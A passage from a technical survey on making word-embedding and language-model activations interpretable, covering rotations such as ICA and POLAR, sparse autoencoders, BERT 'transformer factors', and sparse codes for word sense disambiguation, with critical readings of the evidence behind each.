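| Varimax, slanted axes | 1.40 | 1.22 | 0.422 | 0.624 | 0.755 | 0.820 |

The true rotations match the original vectors exactly on similarity and analogies because these tasks use only cosines, which rotation preserves. Sparse coding does better on film reviews and noun phrases but worse on analogies.

The rotated axes are clearly more coherent than the original ones. The comparison with sparse coding is less convincing, because by this measure sparse codes are even less coherent than the original vectors, whereas people judged them more coherent in both intrusion studies. The paper doesn't specify whether it measured distances between the original vectors or between the codes. If it used the codes, most pairs of words would share few elements and be almost at right angles. Nearly all distances would then be close to 1, and so would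 the ratio, however well the top words fit together.

Each rotated axis has a positive and a negative end, and usually one end is clearer than the other. When Park and colleagues scored only the end with the larger values, the ratio for parsimax rose from 1.60 to 2.44. Sometimes the two ends hold words that often follow each other. For example, one axis has "depends", "depend" and "rely" at one end and "on", "upon" and "onto" at the other.

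All these scores use only the top words. Zobnin considers a measure that covers the whole vocabulary. For each pair of words, it multiplies together their coordinates on an axis and their inner product, then adds up the results over all pairs. An axis scores well if similar words have similar values on it. For any pair, the coordinate products summed over all axes equal the inner product, so the axis scores add up to the sum of squared inner products. No rotation can change this total, so by this measure a rotation can make some axes more interpretable only by making others less so.

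### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) comes from signal processing, where it can separate the voices in a recording of several people talking at once. It first whitens the data, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives them the same variance. It then looks for the rotation that makes the distribution on each axis as far from normal as possible, because a mixture of many independent signals looks more like a normal distribution than the individual signals do, by the central limit theorem. Whitening changes the distances between words, so only the rotation preserves the geometry.

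In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira applied ICA to 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors. "Ferrari" has high values on an axis for cars and on one for Italian things, and "Kurosawa" on axes for film and for Japan. On a similar distance ratio, ICA scored 1.57, varimax 1.26 and principal component analysis (PCA) 1.13. ICA vectors also kept the most information when they set all but each word's largest coordinates to zero.

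Musil and Mareček ran intrusion tests for *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*. Annotators found the intruder in 42% of questions for ICA and 31% for the original word2vec dimensions. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the scores were about 46% for ICA, 28% for word2vec and 27% for PCA. PCA may do badly because it packs as much variation as possible into its first axes and leaves mostly noise for the rest.

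ICA axes also combine well. When Musil and Mareček multiplied each word's value on a "sound" axis by its value on an "animals" axis, the top words were "growl", "barking" and "purr". ICA was also more stable than SPINE, since a second run closely reproduced a large share of the ICA axes.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran ICA separately on vectors for seven languages and matched the resulting axes. In each language they found axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. They call this structure universal, but the axes match only roughly across languages. When they used the axes to translate English words into five other languages, the top answer was right 19% of the time, compared with 85% for a linear map trained on translated word pairs and 1% for PCA.

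### Isolating one known property

Labelled examples make the search much easier. Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, wanted a single axis to carry all the information about a property such as sentiment. Their method, Densifier, starts from a list of positive and negative words. It learns a rotation matrix that pushes words with different labels apart on that axis and pulls words with the same label together. After each training step the matrix is no longer exactly a rotation, so the program replaces it with the nearest rotation matrix.

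On a public test of sentiment scores for words and phrases, the resulting axis had a rank correlation of 0.654 with the reference scores, compared with 0.626 for the competition winner. With only 77 training words, the correlation was still 0.627. Adding more axes barely improved sentiment prediction. Classifying whole tweets needed slightly more dimensions, with an accuracy of 66.6% using the original 400, 66.2% using 40 and 64.6% using four.

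Small embeddings trained from scratch did not work as well. The 400-dimensional vectors gave a correlation of 0.661 on another sentiment list, and 60-dimensional ones gave 0.568. Word2vec apparently needs many dimensions to learn the information during training, even if one dimension is enough to store it afterwards.

Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, simplified the method by squaring the distances. For an axis direction q of length one, the problem becomes to maximise

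qᵀAq

The matrix A is a weighted sum of the products ddᵀ, where d is the difference vector of a pair of labelled words. Products are added for pairs whose labels differ and subtracted for pairs whose labels agree, with a separate weight for each kind of pair. The best q is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue, which can be computed directly, without a learning rate. The average correlation over eight tests was 0.581, compared with 0.580 for Densifier. An ordinary linear classifier (a support vector machine) reached 0.618, so the special objective seems unnecessary for a single property.

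An isolated axis is also easy to remove. Dufter and Schütze deleted a gender axis and compared each occupation's cosine similarity to "man" with its similarity to "woman". The largest gap fell from 0.23, for "actress", to 0.11, for "lawyer", so some of the gender information was spread over other directions.

### Antonym pairs as axes

*The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) names every axis in advance. It borrows the semantic differential, a psychological test in which people rate a concept on scales such as cold to hot. Each axis is the difference between the vectors of two antonyms, and "Alaska" should fall towards the cold end of the cold–hot axis.

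POLAR uses 1,468 antonym pairs for 300-dimensional vectors, so its axes form an overcomplete dictionary. It computes the weights with the pseudo-inverse, a fixed matrix that gives the exact code with the smallest sum of squared weights, rather than searching for a sparse code. For the three directions in the plane, this writes d₁ as (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) instead of (1, 0, 0). The step is fast and linear, but it spreads weight over many axes. With close to 300 pairs, the method breaks down because some combinations of axes almost cancel, and tiny differences between words then require very large weights.

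POLAR lowered accuracy on analogies from 74.0% to 70.4% with word2vec and from 75.1% to 72.7% with GloVe. Accuracy on most other classification tasks rose or fell by less than three points. Word similarity scores mostly fell with word2vec but rose with GloVe, for example from 0.374 to 0.455 on SimLex. The pseudo-inverse, somewhat like whitening, shrinks the directions along which the antonym pairs differ most, which may explain the gain.

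Mathew and colleagues tested the labels by showing three people 100 words, each with its five strongest axes and five random weak ones. The participants chose the five axes that best described each word. Their favourite was among POLAR's top five 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All five choices matched POLAR's only 9% of the time. Some labels are hard to interpret even though they came from a dictionary. The second-strongest axis for "phone" is fix–science, and one of the strongest for "apple" is company–loneliness.

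### Comparisons on language models

Recent studies have compared rotations with sparse autoencoders on contextual activations. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests how well each method finds where a model stores a variable, such as the continent of a city. The test replaces the chosen features with their values from another prompt and checks whether the answer changes as expected. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation for each variable, while the other methods learn which ready-made features to swap. The table shows average accuracy across layers, in percent.

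| Features | Continent, Gemma 2 | Continent, Llama 3.1 | Answer position, Gemma 2 | Answer position, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation (DAS) | 75 | 75 | 77 | 77 |
| Original coordinates | 66 | 68 | 63 | 66 |
| PCA | 63 | 62 | 52 | 53 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 64 | 64 | 51 | 58 |
| Whole vector | 48 | 53 | 44 | 46 |

DAS's lead is unsurprising, since it builds its directions for the variable being tested. It's more striking that sparse autoencoders do no better than the original coordinates. This is evidence against using them to locate a variable that a researcher can already name, but it doesn't test their main use, finding features nobody has specified. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods in a later competition on the same benchmark, so rotation doesn't set the upper limit on performance.

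Sparse autoencoders describe activations with few numbers much better than PCA does. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the two on nine language models, with 64 coefficients per token for each method. On Llama 3.1 8B, PCA left 59% of the variance unexplained, even with the best 64 axes selected separately for each token, while the autoencoder left 25%. Across the nine models, PCA's error was 1.5 to 2.6 times the autoencoder's. However, PCA is a weak baseline because it isn't designed to find sparse axes. ICA would have been a better test of what a rotation can do.

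In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that earlier work underestimated ICA because standard software often fails on language model activations, where a few unusually long vectors keep some axes from settling. They scaled all activations to the same length and accepted a layer once 95% of its axes were stable, which raised the number of usable layers in GPT-2 from two to ten out of twelve. Annotators labeled 127 of 150 randomly chosen components from three models with high confidence.

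Liu and Han trained classifiers on a handful of features to compare the methods' usefulness. ICA was competitive with public sparse autoencoders and better than PCA. Liu and Han also removed the features most associated with one topic and measured whether classifiers for other topics got worse. ICA was more selective when they removed few features, and the autoencoders matched or beat it when they removed many.

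Most ICA components have a moderately similar autoencoder feature, but some have no close match. In a sentence about depositing a check at a bank, one ICA component from GPT-2 was active on "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while autoencoder features mostly responded to single words or short spans.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the space into groups of several dimensions instead of single axes. This suits concepts that take more than one number to represent, though the divisions are still too coarse.

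### When to use which

A supervised direction is the obvious choice for a property that someone can label. An orthogonal rotation is better if later steps depend on distances between words, as analogies do. An overcomplete dictionary is worth using when the vectors contain many more meanings than dimensions and each vector uses only a few, as with fine-grained topics and word senses.

Training dictionaries for language models can take a lot of computing power. According to Liu and Han, the public autoencoders for Gemma 2 took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Their own method needs one million activations per layer, and they recommend it for a first look before training a larger dictionary.

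Axes can be readable even when there are too few of them. In the plane with three meanings, the usual two axes have d₁ at the right end, d₂ at the top and d₃ at the bottom. The words furthest toward each of these ends all share one meaning, so the axes would pass an intrusion test, even though two of the three meanings still need both coordinates.

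## Transformer factors: one dictionary for all layers of BERT

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun (2021) applied sparse coding to contextual activations rather than word embeddings. They learned a single dictionary for activations from different layers of BERT and called its elements transformer factors. Their method is very similar to the one for word factors, which Chen and Olshausen had also worked on.

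At the time, researchers often studied transformers with probing tasks, in which they trained a small classifier to predict a known label, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of one layer. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but this method only detects properties that someone has thought to label. Sparse coding needs no labels, so Yun and colleagues hoped it would also reveal patterns nobody was looking for.

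### Why the layers might share a dictionary

Each layer of BERT has skip connections, which add the layer's input to whatever the layer computes. If the layers did nothing else, a word's vector after layer 3 would be

x₃ = x₀ + u₁ + u₂ + u₃

where x₀ is the input vector and each u is the contribution of one layer. Anything that layer 1 adds is then still present after layer 3. Separate dictionaries would have to learn the same directions again for every layer, and someone would then have to work out which elements correspond. With a shared dictionary, factor 30 is the same direction everywhere.

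In BERT the sum is only approximate, because a normalisation step after each addition brings the vector back to a standard size, so earlier contributions shrink as later ones are added. If each layer added a vector half as long as the current one and at right angles to it, restoring the original length would multiply everything by 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89, and only about 26% of the input vector would remain after twelve layers. The normalisation also rescales each coordinate separately, which can change a factor's direction and is therefore more of a problem for a shared dictionary.

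### Learning the factors

The method treats a token's activation at each layer as a separate data point x. It alternates between two problems. To find the code a of one activation, with the dictionary D fixed, it minimises

½‖x − Da‖² + λ · (sum of the weights in a)

and allows no negative weights. To improve the dictionary, it minimises the sum over all activations of

½‖x − Da‖² / f

where f is the frequency of the token, and no dictionary element may be longer than 1. (The paper's printed formula puts the frequency weights between the dictionary and the codes, where the matrix sizes don't match, so this is presumably what it means.) credwood, in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, an informal note on adapting the code to GPT-style models, also describes weighting each token's error by its inverse frequency.

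If "the" is 10,000 times as common as another token, it appears in 10,000 times as many batches, but each of its errors counts only 1/10,000 as much, so the two tokens have about the same total influence on the dictionary. Word factors, by contrast, depend mostly on common words. Equal influence is a drawback for contextual activations, because words like "the" vary the most across contexts and training gives that variation no extra weight.

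Yun and colleagues used the smaller version of BERT, with 768 numbers per activation. They tried penalties λ from 0.03 to 3 and settled on 0.27. For each batch of 200 activations, the program found the codes with 1,000 steps of FISTA, the algorithm also used for word factors, and then updated the dictionary once. Training took 200,000 batches, or 40 million activations, and about two days on one graphics card.

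According to credwood, the code uses only every other layer, and the published examples do all come from even-numbered layers. The "sentences" are pieces of text cut to a certain length, so many begin or end mid-sentence.

The paper doesn't state how many factors the dictionary has. It says only that there are typically more factors than dimensions, which would make the dictionary overcomplete. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), however, describes the work as non-overcomplete dictionary learning. The paper shows some two dozen factors, with numbers up to 386, but these don't establish which description is right. A random sample from an overcomplete dictionary, with more than 768 factors, would almost certainly include higher numbers, but the researchers may have looked through only the first few hundred.

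The dictionary's size matters because non-negative codes need at least 769 elements to reach every point in a 768-dimensional space. A smaller dictionary would miss some directions, which might matter little if BERT's activations barely extend in those directions. But the paper gives no reconstruction error, so it's unclear how much of the activations the factors describe.

### Locating a factor by layer

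To find out where BERT develops a pattern, Yun and colleagues calculate an importance score for each factor at each layer:

importance = average of the factor's 1,000 largest weights at that layer

For some factors, this score peaks in the early layers and then slowly declines. These low-level factors usually represent one meaning of a word. For other factors, the score rises slowly and peaks after layer 6. These include mid-level factors, which represent patterns within a sentence, and high-level factors, which depend on longer stretches of text. Mid-level and high-level factors have similar curves across layers, so the researchers had to read examples to tell them apart.

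The same plot for BERT's original coordinates shows no particular pattern, which is some evidence that the factors capture something the coordinates do not. But a score based on the 1,000 largest weights is a poor measure of a factor's typical behaviour, because a factor that is strong in 1,000 places and absent elsewhere can get the same score as one that is active in half of all activations.

### A word sense: "left" as a verb

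Factor 30 responds to the word "left". At layer 0, its strongest examples use the word in several senses, as in a man who left his family, the left wing of a party and a left hand. By layer 2, most examples are about leaving, although one refers to what was left of a tropical depression. At layer 4, all the examples in the main text are about leaving, such as employees who left and a soul that left the body.

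Yun and colleagues checked this on the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts in which every word is hand-labeled by part of speech. They compared "left" as a verb with all its other uses. At layer 0, the average weight of factor 30 was the same for both groups. At layer 2 it was higher for the verb uses, and at layer 4 the two groups' weights hardly overlapped.

They then trained a logistic regression to recognise the verb from this one weight and compared it with two part-of-speech taggers.

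| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron tagger | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| BERT fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Logistic regression on factor 30, layer 4 | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |

A single factor does better than two supervised taggers, which Yun and colleagues find fascinating, but the logistic regression that uses the factor is also supervised. It learns from labelled examples of "left" where to put the cut-off for this one word, while the taggers have to label every word in the language. Yun and colleagues also picked the word and the factor after seeing that the two worked well together, and a lead of 0.2 points over fine-tuned BERT could easily be chance.

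A better comparison would train the same logistic regression on all 768 coordinates of layer 4, to show how much information the factor leaves out, or on the best single coordinate, to show whether sparse coding was necessary. It's still notable that a direction learned without labels separates the verb so well, and on texts from a different source.

The factor seems to represent the verb "leave" in general rather than the specific meaning the paper gives it, "leaving, exiting". Among the 15 examples for layer 4 in the appendix, one man left everything to his son, another had left a story unfinished, and a government had left thousands unemployed. The Brown corpus test can't separate these meanings, because "left" is a verb in all of them.

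Other low-level factors separate meanings less well. Factor 33 is labeled "light" in the sense of what makes things visible. The published version calls an example about a light-brown Volkswagen a rare exception, but at least seven of the 15 examples in the appendix use another meaning. These include pirates shown in a sympathetic light, a light-industrial building and a toy company named Early Light. The factor seems to represent the word more than any one of its senses. Factor 47, however, covers several words, with examples about trees and other plants.

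### Runs of adjectives

Factor 35 is a mid-level factor that Yun and colleagues interpret as a run of adjectives. The pattern begins to appear at layer 4 and is reliable by layer 8. One of the strongest examples describes an album as "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". To test their interpretation, the researchers edited this sentence and measured the factor's weight on one word at layer 8.

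| Text | Weight of factor 35 |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives, such as "delightful" and "lively" | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives, such as "heartbroken" and "boring" | 8.2 |
| New sentence calling a book "innovative, beautiful and brilliant" | 7.9 |
| Three of the adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives: "natural, smooth, rock, electronic" | 6.2 |
| Three of the adjectives replaced by a marker for unknown words | 5.3 |
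| Unrelated sentence about a battle with balloons | 0.0 |

They conclude that the weight is higher the closer a text is to the pattern. The table only partly supports this. With three adjectives removed, the sentence has few adjectives left in a row, but the weight is still 7.8. With neutral adjectives, it has a full row of them, but the weight falls to 6.2. The factor therefore seems to respond to opinions as well as to adjectives in a row.

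Most of the published examples for this factor come from reviews of albums, films and games, where strings of opinionated adjectives are common. A phrase like "a small, round, wooden table" would help separate the two explanations, because it has a string of adjectives but doesn't read like a review. The balloon sentence has no such string and doesn't read like a review either, so its zero activation shows only that the factor isn't always active.

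Even so, this is the most informative kind of test in the paper. Editing a sentence can show which part of it matters, which a list of top examples can't, and so can prove a label wrong.

### Unit conversions and other sentence patterns

Factor 13 represents unit conversions at layer 10, as in "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". At each layer, Yun and colleagues counted how many of the 200 words with the highest weights fit this description. They did the same for nine other mid-level factors, five of which are in the table.

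| Factor | Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Unit conversion in brackets | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| 184 | Institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| 86 | Sports seasons, such as 2005–06 | 0% | 100% | 85% | 95.5% |
| 195 | Lists of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 225 | US places written as city, state | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91% | 77.5% |
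| 42 | Something unfortunate happened | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At layers 4 and 6, factor 13 responds to other text with brackets, such as film credits and journal volume numbers. Yun and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT builds the pattern gradually, starting with brackets and numbers. That's plausible, but the same direction could also represent different things at different layers. Either way, a single label doesn't fit the factor throughout the network. BERT might still recognise unit conversions at layer 6 despite the zeros, since another factor might represent them there.

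The researchers wrote each description after looking at a factor's top examples, then counted how often it fit the top examples. A broad description makes a high percentage easy to reach. For example, "something unfortunate happened" covers a broken foot, a case of typhus, a fire and a suspension for drunk driving. The percentages also don't show how often the pattern occurs without activating the factor.

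Many of the top examples also aren't independent. Six of the 15 examples for factor 102, which represents African names, contain the name Mwanga, and several are overlapping pieces of the same passage. The 200 words behind each percentage may therefore come from far fewer than 200 different texts.

The appendix labels several more factors without giving percentages, and some of the labels fit poorly. Factor 24 is labelled "male name", but its examples include the mushroom *Mutinus elegans* and the dinosaur *Camarasaurus grandis*. Most of its examples have a second part after a name, such as "Jr.", "the elder" or "elegans", and that pattern may describe the factor better. Factor 99 is labelled "past tense", which is much too broad. In all 15 of its examples, a publication, critic or company ranks, reviews or releases something, as in "Rolling Stone ranked".

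### Repeated text, and tracing a factor to the input words

The highest-level factors depend on long stretches of text, so the word with the highest weight often doesn't reveal what the factor responds to. Yun and colleagues use LIME, a general method for explaining a model's output, to find out which words in the text matter. For one factor at one position, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a few random words replaced by a marker for unknown words.
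2. Run every copy through BERT, compute the sparse code at the chosen position, and record the factor's weight.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts this weight from which words are still present. Copies closer to the original count more, and a penalty keeps the model's coefficients small.
4. Keep the words with the largest coefficients and fit the model again using only those.

Suppose a factor has a weight of 8 in the original text, 5 without the first of two words, 6 without the second, and 3 without both. The linear model is then 3 + 3 (if the first word is present) + 2 (if the second is present). The visualisation colours the text so that the most important words are the reddest.

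Factor 322 responds to the beginning of a biography, and its coloured words are the person's name, date of birth, family relations and career. They make the label more convincing because they show that the factor combines these details instead of reacting only to the word "born".

Factor 297 responds to repeated text at layer 10. In one example the song title "Can't Get You Out of My Head" appears twice, and in another a list of airline passengers uses almost the same phrase three times. Yun and colleagues suggest that BERT detects nearly identical vectors at this layer, whatever the words are. This factor is especially interesting because repetition is a relation between parts of a text.

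However, LIME is a poor tool for detecting such a relation, because its model only adds up the effects of individual words. Suppose the weight is 8 if both copies of a phrase are present and 0 if either is missing. Counting all four cases equally and ignoring the penalty, the best linear model starts at −2 and adds 4 for each copy present. It therefore predicts 6 instead of 8 for the full text, and 2 instead of 0 for a text with only one copy. Both copies turn red, much as they would if each activated the factor by itself. Masking several words with the same marker also introduces a new repetition into the text.

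The appendix weakens the claim that every top example has an obviously repetitive structure. In some examples only a name recurs, such as Krivenko, the name of a character, and many ordinary texts repeat names. Yun and colleagues tested factor 35 on edited sentences but report no such test for factor 297. An easy one would be to insert a random phrase once in one copy of a text and twice in another, then compare the weights.

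### Does a factor persist from layer to layer?

Yun and colleagues conclude from the fairly smooth importance curves that a strong feature from the early layers persists to the end with a gradually falling weight. The skip connections make this plausible. But the score uses the top 1,000 activations at each layer separately, and these can belong to different words in different texts. A factor that appears at layer 4 in some texts, layer 6 in others and layer 8 in the rest could have a smooth curve without ever persisting.

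The closest later test suggests that this does happen. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one sparse autoencoder on all layers of a transformer, mainly using the Pythia family of small GPT-style models. They also expected elements to switch on at a token and stay active in later layers. Across 10 million tokens, many elements were active at several layers. But for any one token, an element was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. The variance in an element's active layer was about a hundred times larger across tokens than for a single token.

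One possible reason is that the same feature points in a slightly different direction at each layer. Lawson and colleagues tested this by first applying a learned linear map to translate each layer's activations into the form they have at the last layer, but the results were much the same.

These findings don't refute the claim about BERT. The autoencoder allows only 32 active elements per activation in the main experiments, so a feature with a falling weight could still be present but no longer among the 32 strongest. The models are also different, and the dictionary has 64 times as many elements as dimensions, which is probably far more than Yun and colleagues used. In larger models, elements were active at more layers. For factor 30, the Brown corpus test is better evidence than the importance curve because it compares the same uses of "left" at several layers. The factor favours verbs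 at both layer 2 and layer 4, so in many cases it must persist at least to layer 4.

A shared dictionary does seem able to describe the activations. Lawson and colleagues found that their shared autoencoders reconstructed activations about as well as separate ones for each layer. The shared ones left 8% to 11% of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models, 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B.

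*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) is more sceptical, warning that differences between activations at different depths will strongly affect a shared dictionary. For example, activation vectors grow longer from layer to layer in the GPT-style models that Lawson and colleagues studied, so the team rescaled the vectors before training. BERT's normalisation steps probably make this less of a problem.

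### Missing baselines and interventions

Yun and colleagues describe the factors as relatively reliable, but they never rated a random sample to estimate what share of the dictionary is interpretable. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, had estimated how many of their word factors had no clear meaning. In the published version of their paper, Yun and colleagues acknowledge the risk of cherry-picking and offer a website where readers can check other factors individually.

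The paper also lacks a comparison with other directions. Yun and colleagues say that BERT's original coordinates have no clear meaning, but they don't score them against the factors, and they don't try PCA or ICA. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* later made such comparisons, using a language model to score features from two places in a small Pythia model. The features from sparse coding scored higher than every baseline tested.

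Yun and colleagues also did not learn a dictionary for a BERT with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still contain information about the input words. Some of its factors would probably respond to one word or a group of neighbouring words, and their top examples might look coherent. The missing comparison matters most for factors like 33, which seems mainly to identify the word "light". A random network seems less likely to produce factor 30's separation of verbs from other uses, but only the experiment could rule it out.

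Finally, none of the tests show that BERT uses the factors. One could subtract factor 30 from the activation of "left" at layer 4, let the remaining layers run, and see whether BERT becomes worse at predicting a hidden word nearby. If the prediction didn't change, the factor would describe the activation without having much effect on what BERT does next. Templeton and colleagues intervened in this way on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger language model, and found that changing a feature could change the model's behaviour in ways that matched the feature's label.

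## Sparse codes of contextual activations for telling senses apart

Yun and colleagues showed that one factor could separate the verb "left" from the word's other uses. In *Sparsity Makes Sense* (2020), Berend tested sparse codes of BERT's activations on a much larger scale, using all the elements in a code for word sense disambiguation, the task of picking the right WordNet sense for each occurrence of a word. This method learns from text in which people have labelled the senses, whereas discourse atoms suggested a word's possible senses without any labels.

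### From active elements to senses

The method works as follows:

1. Run BERT on SemCor, a collection of texts in which about 226,000 words have hand-assigned WordNet senses, and take the activation of each labelled word.
2. Learn a dictionary from these activations with an L1 penalty, which gives each labelled word a sparse code.
3. Count how often each element is active for each sense, and convert the counts into association scores.
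4. To label a new word, compute its code with the same dictionary. For each of its possible senses, multiply the weights in the code by the sense's association scores and add up the results. The sense with the highest total wins.

Several formulas could measure the association. Ficsor and Berend (2021), in *Changing the Basis of Contextual Representations with Explicit Semantics*, use the one that had given Berend the best scores:

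φ(s, i) = max(0, log[p(s, i) / (p(s) p(i))] / −log p(s, i))

This is the normalised PMI from the coherence measures, with negative values replaced by zero. Each active element of each labelled word counts as one sense-element pair. p(s, i) is the share of pairs that combine sense s with element i, and p(s) and p(i) are the shares that contain s and i, respectively.

Suppose there are ten labelled uses of "tie" as a garment and ten as a drawn match. The table shows how many of these uses activate each of three invented elements, followed by the association score.

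| | Clothing element | Sport element | Noun element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garment | 8 uses, φ = 0.36 | 2 uses, φ = 0 | 10 uses, φ = 0 |
| Drawn match | 1 use, φ = 0 | 9 uses, φ = 0.33 | 10 uses, φ = 0 |
| Weights of a new use | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The garment gets a total of 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 and the drawn match gets 1.2 × 0.33 = 0.40, so the program chooses the drawn match. The noun element has by far the largest weight but does not affect the choice, because it is equally common with both senses.

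The counts record only whether an element is active. If weights could be negative, words with positive and negative weights on an element would be counted the same way, so non-negative codes suit this method better.

### Scores on the benchmark

Berend's method reached an F-score of 78.8 on five standard test sets combined. A simpler method skips the dictionary and gives each word the sense of the labelled word with the most similar BERT activation. Hadiwinoto, Ng and Gan (2019) tried this nearest-neighbour method with the smaller version of BERT in *Improved Word Sense Disambiguation Using Pre-Trained Contextualized Word Representations*. It scored 71.0, or 72.3 when the input also included the neighbouring sentences. Always choosing a word's most frequent sense scored 65.6. These three scores are averages over four of the test sets, and pooling all five would lower the 72.3 to about 71.6.

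The gap of about seven points does not measure the benefit of sparse coding alone, because the nearest-neighbour method relies on a single labelled sentence while Berend's association scores combine all the examples of a sense. Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, found that the nearest-neighbour method performs much worse when examples are scarce, since the closest sentence may be similar in structure rather than in the sense of the word. SemCor averages only about seven examples per word sense, and many senses have one or two.

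The choice of layer seems to matter less, at least for dense activations. Hadiwinoto and colleagues trained a classifier that could combine all of BERT's layers. It scored 73.9, and one that used only the last layer scored 73.7.

For several years, the best systems scored between 79 and 83 on these test sets. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) report in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* that the best large language models now reach about 95% on a version with corrected labels. They also had language models relabel SemCor and retrained three older systems on it, changing nothing else. The systems improved by several points, even on test sets that had not been relabelled. Errors in SemCor had therefore been lowering their scores, and probably affected Berend's association scores too.

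### Coordinates named after categories

Ficsor and Berend wanted a short list of coordinates that a person could read directly. They gave one coordinate to each of WordNet's 45 broad categories, such as events, parts of the body and verbs of motion. The predicted category is the one with the largest coordinate.

They start from sparse codes with 3,000 elements and whiten them, as ICA does. For each element and category, they then compare the element's values for words in the category with its values for all other words. If both sets of values are normally distributed, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the Hellinger distance H between them is given by

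H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and approaches 1 when they barely overlap. With standard deviations of 1 and means 2 apart, it is about 0.63. The distance is negative if words in the category have the lower mean. Multiplying a word's code by these distances, rescaled so that no category has an advantage, gives the word's 45 coordinates. A final adjustment favours common categories.

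The assumption of normal distributions is doubtful for sparse codes because most of their values are the same. The method still works better on sparse codes than on the dense activations. The table shows accuracy in percent for four models.

| Model | Named coordinates, dense | Named coordinates, sparse | Berend's association scores, sparse | Logistic regression, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 65.0 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 74.0 |
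| RoBERTa | 59.5 | 65.4 | 61.9 | 69.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 63.3 | 70.1 | 67.8 | 76.0 |
| SenseBERT | 66.1 | 74.6 | 74.2 | 79.5 |

Sparse coding improved the named coordinates by 2 to 10 points in all 12 versions of the models that Ficsor and Berend tested. This is better evidence for sparsity than the comparison with nearest neighbours, because the rest of the method stays the same. But an ordinary classifier on the dense activations did even better in every case. The dense activations already contained the information, and sparse coding made it easier for a simple method to find. SenseBERT has an advantage because its training included these categories.

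On a development set, a dictionary of 3,000 elements beat one of 1,500 by 2 to 7 points at each of three penalties. The middle penalty, 0.1, was best for both sizes, though with 3,000 elements it beat the weakest penalty by only 0.9 points, or four words out of 455.

The names depend partly on the formula. Ficsor and Berend compared their coordinate for each category with the one that Berend's association scores produce. For BERT, the average rank correlation was only 0.35, so two coordinates with the same name can order words quite differently.

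### What the labels contribute

A benchmark avoids the main weakness of the published transformer factors, because nobody picks the examples and every wrong answer lowers the score. But the work on transformer factors included an attempt to interpret each factor, whereas here the labels supply the meaning. An element that responds to newspaper style could help identify the "drawn match" sense, and the program would use it without anyone noticing.

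The score also measures the elements in combination, so it can be high even if no single element stands for one sense. A high score shows that the codes preserve differences between senses that BERT's activations already contain. When Wiedemann and colleagues plotted the activations of "bank", some of its senses formed clearly separate clusters without any sparse coding.

### Do autoencoder features separate senses?

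*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests single features and uses labels only for scoring. Its benchmark, PS-Eval, has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For example, "space" means outer space in one sentence and the gap between someone's teeth in another.

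For each sentence, the test finds the feature that activates most on the shared word. Ideally, this is the same feature when the meanings match and a different one when they don't. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features. The first three rows give scores for publicly available autoencoders, and the last two give the scores useless ones would get.

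| Autoencoder | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Top feature chosen at random | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Same top feature for every use of a word | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

In GPT-2, the top feature changes in 38% of the pairs with different meanings and in only 6% of those with the same meaning. It therefore carries some information about the sense, but it usually stays the same even when the meanings differ. In Gemma 2, the figures are 30% and 26%, so the top feature carries almost no information about the sense.

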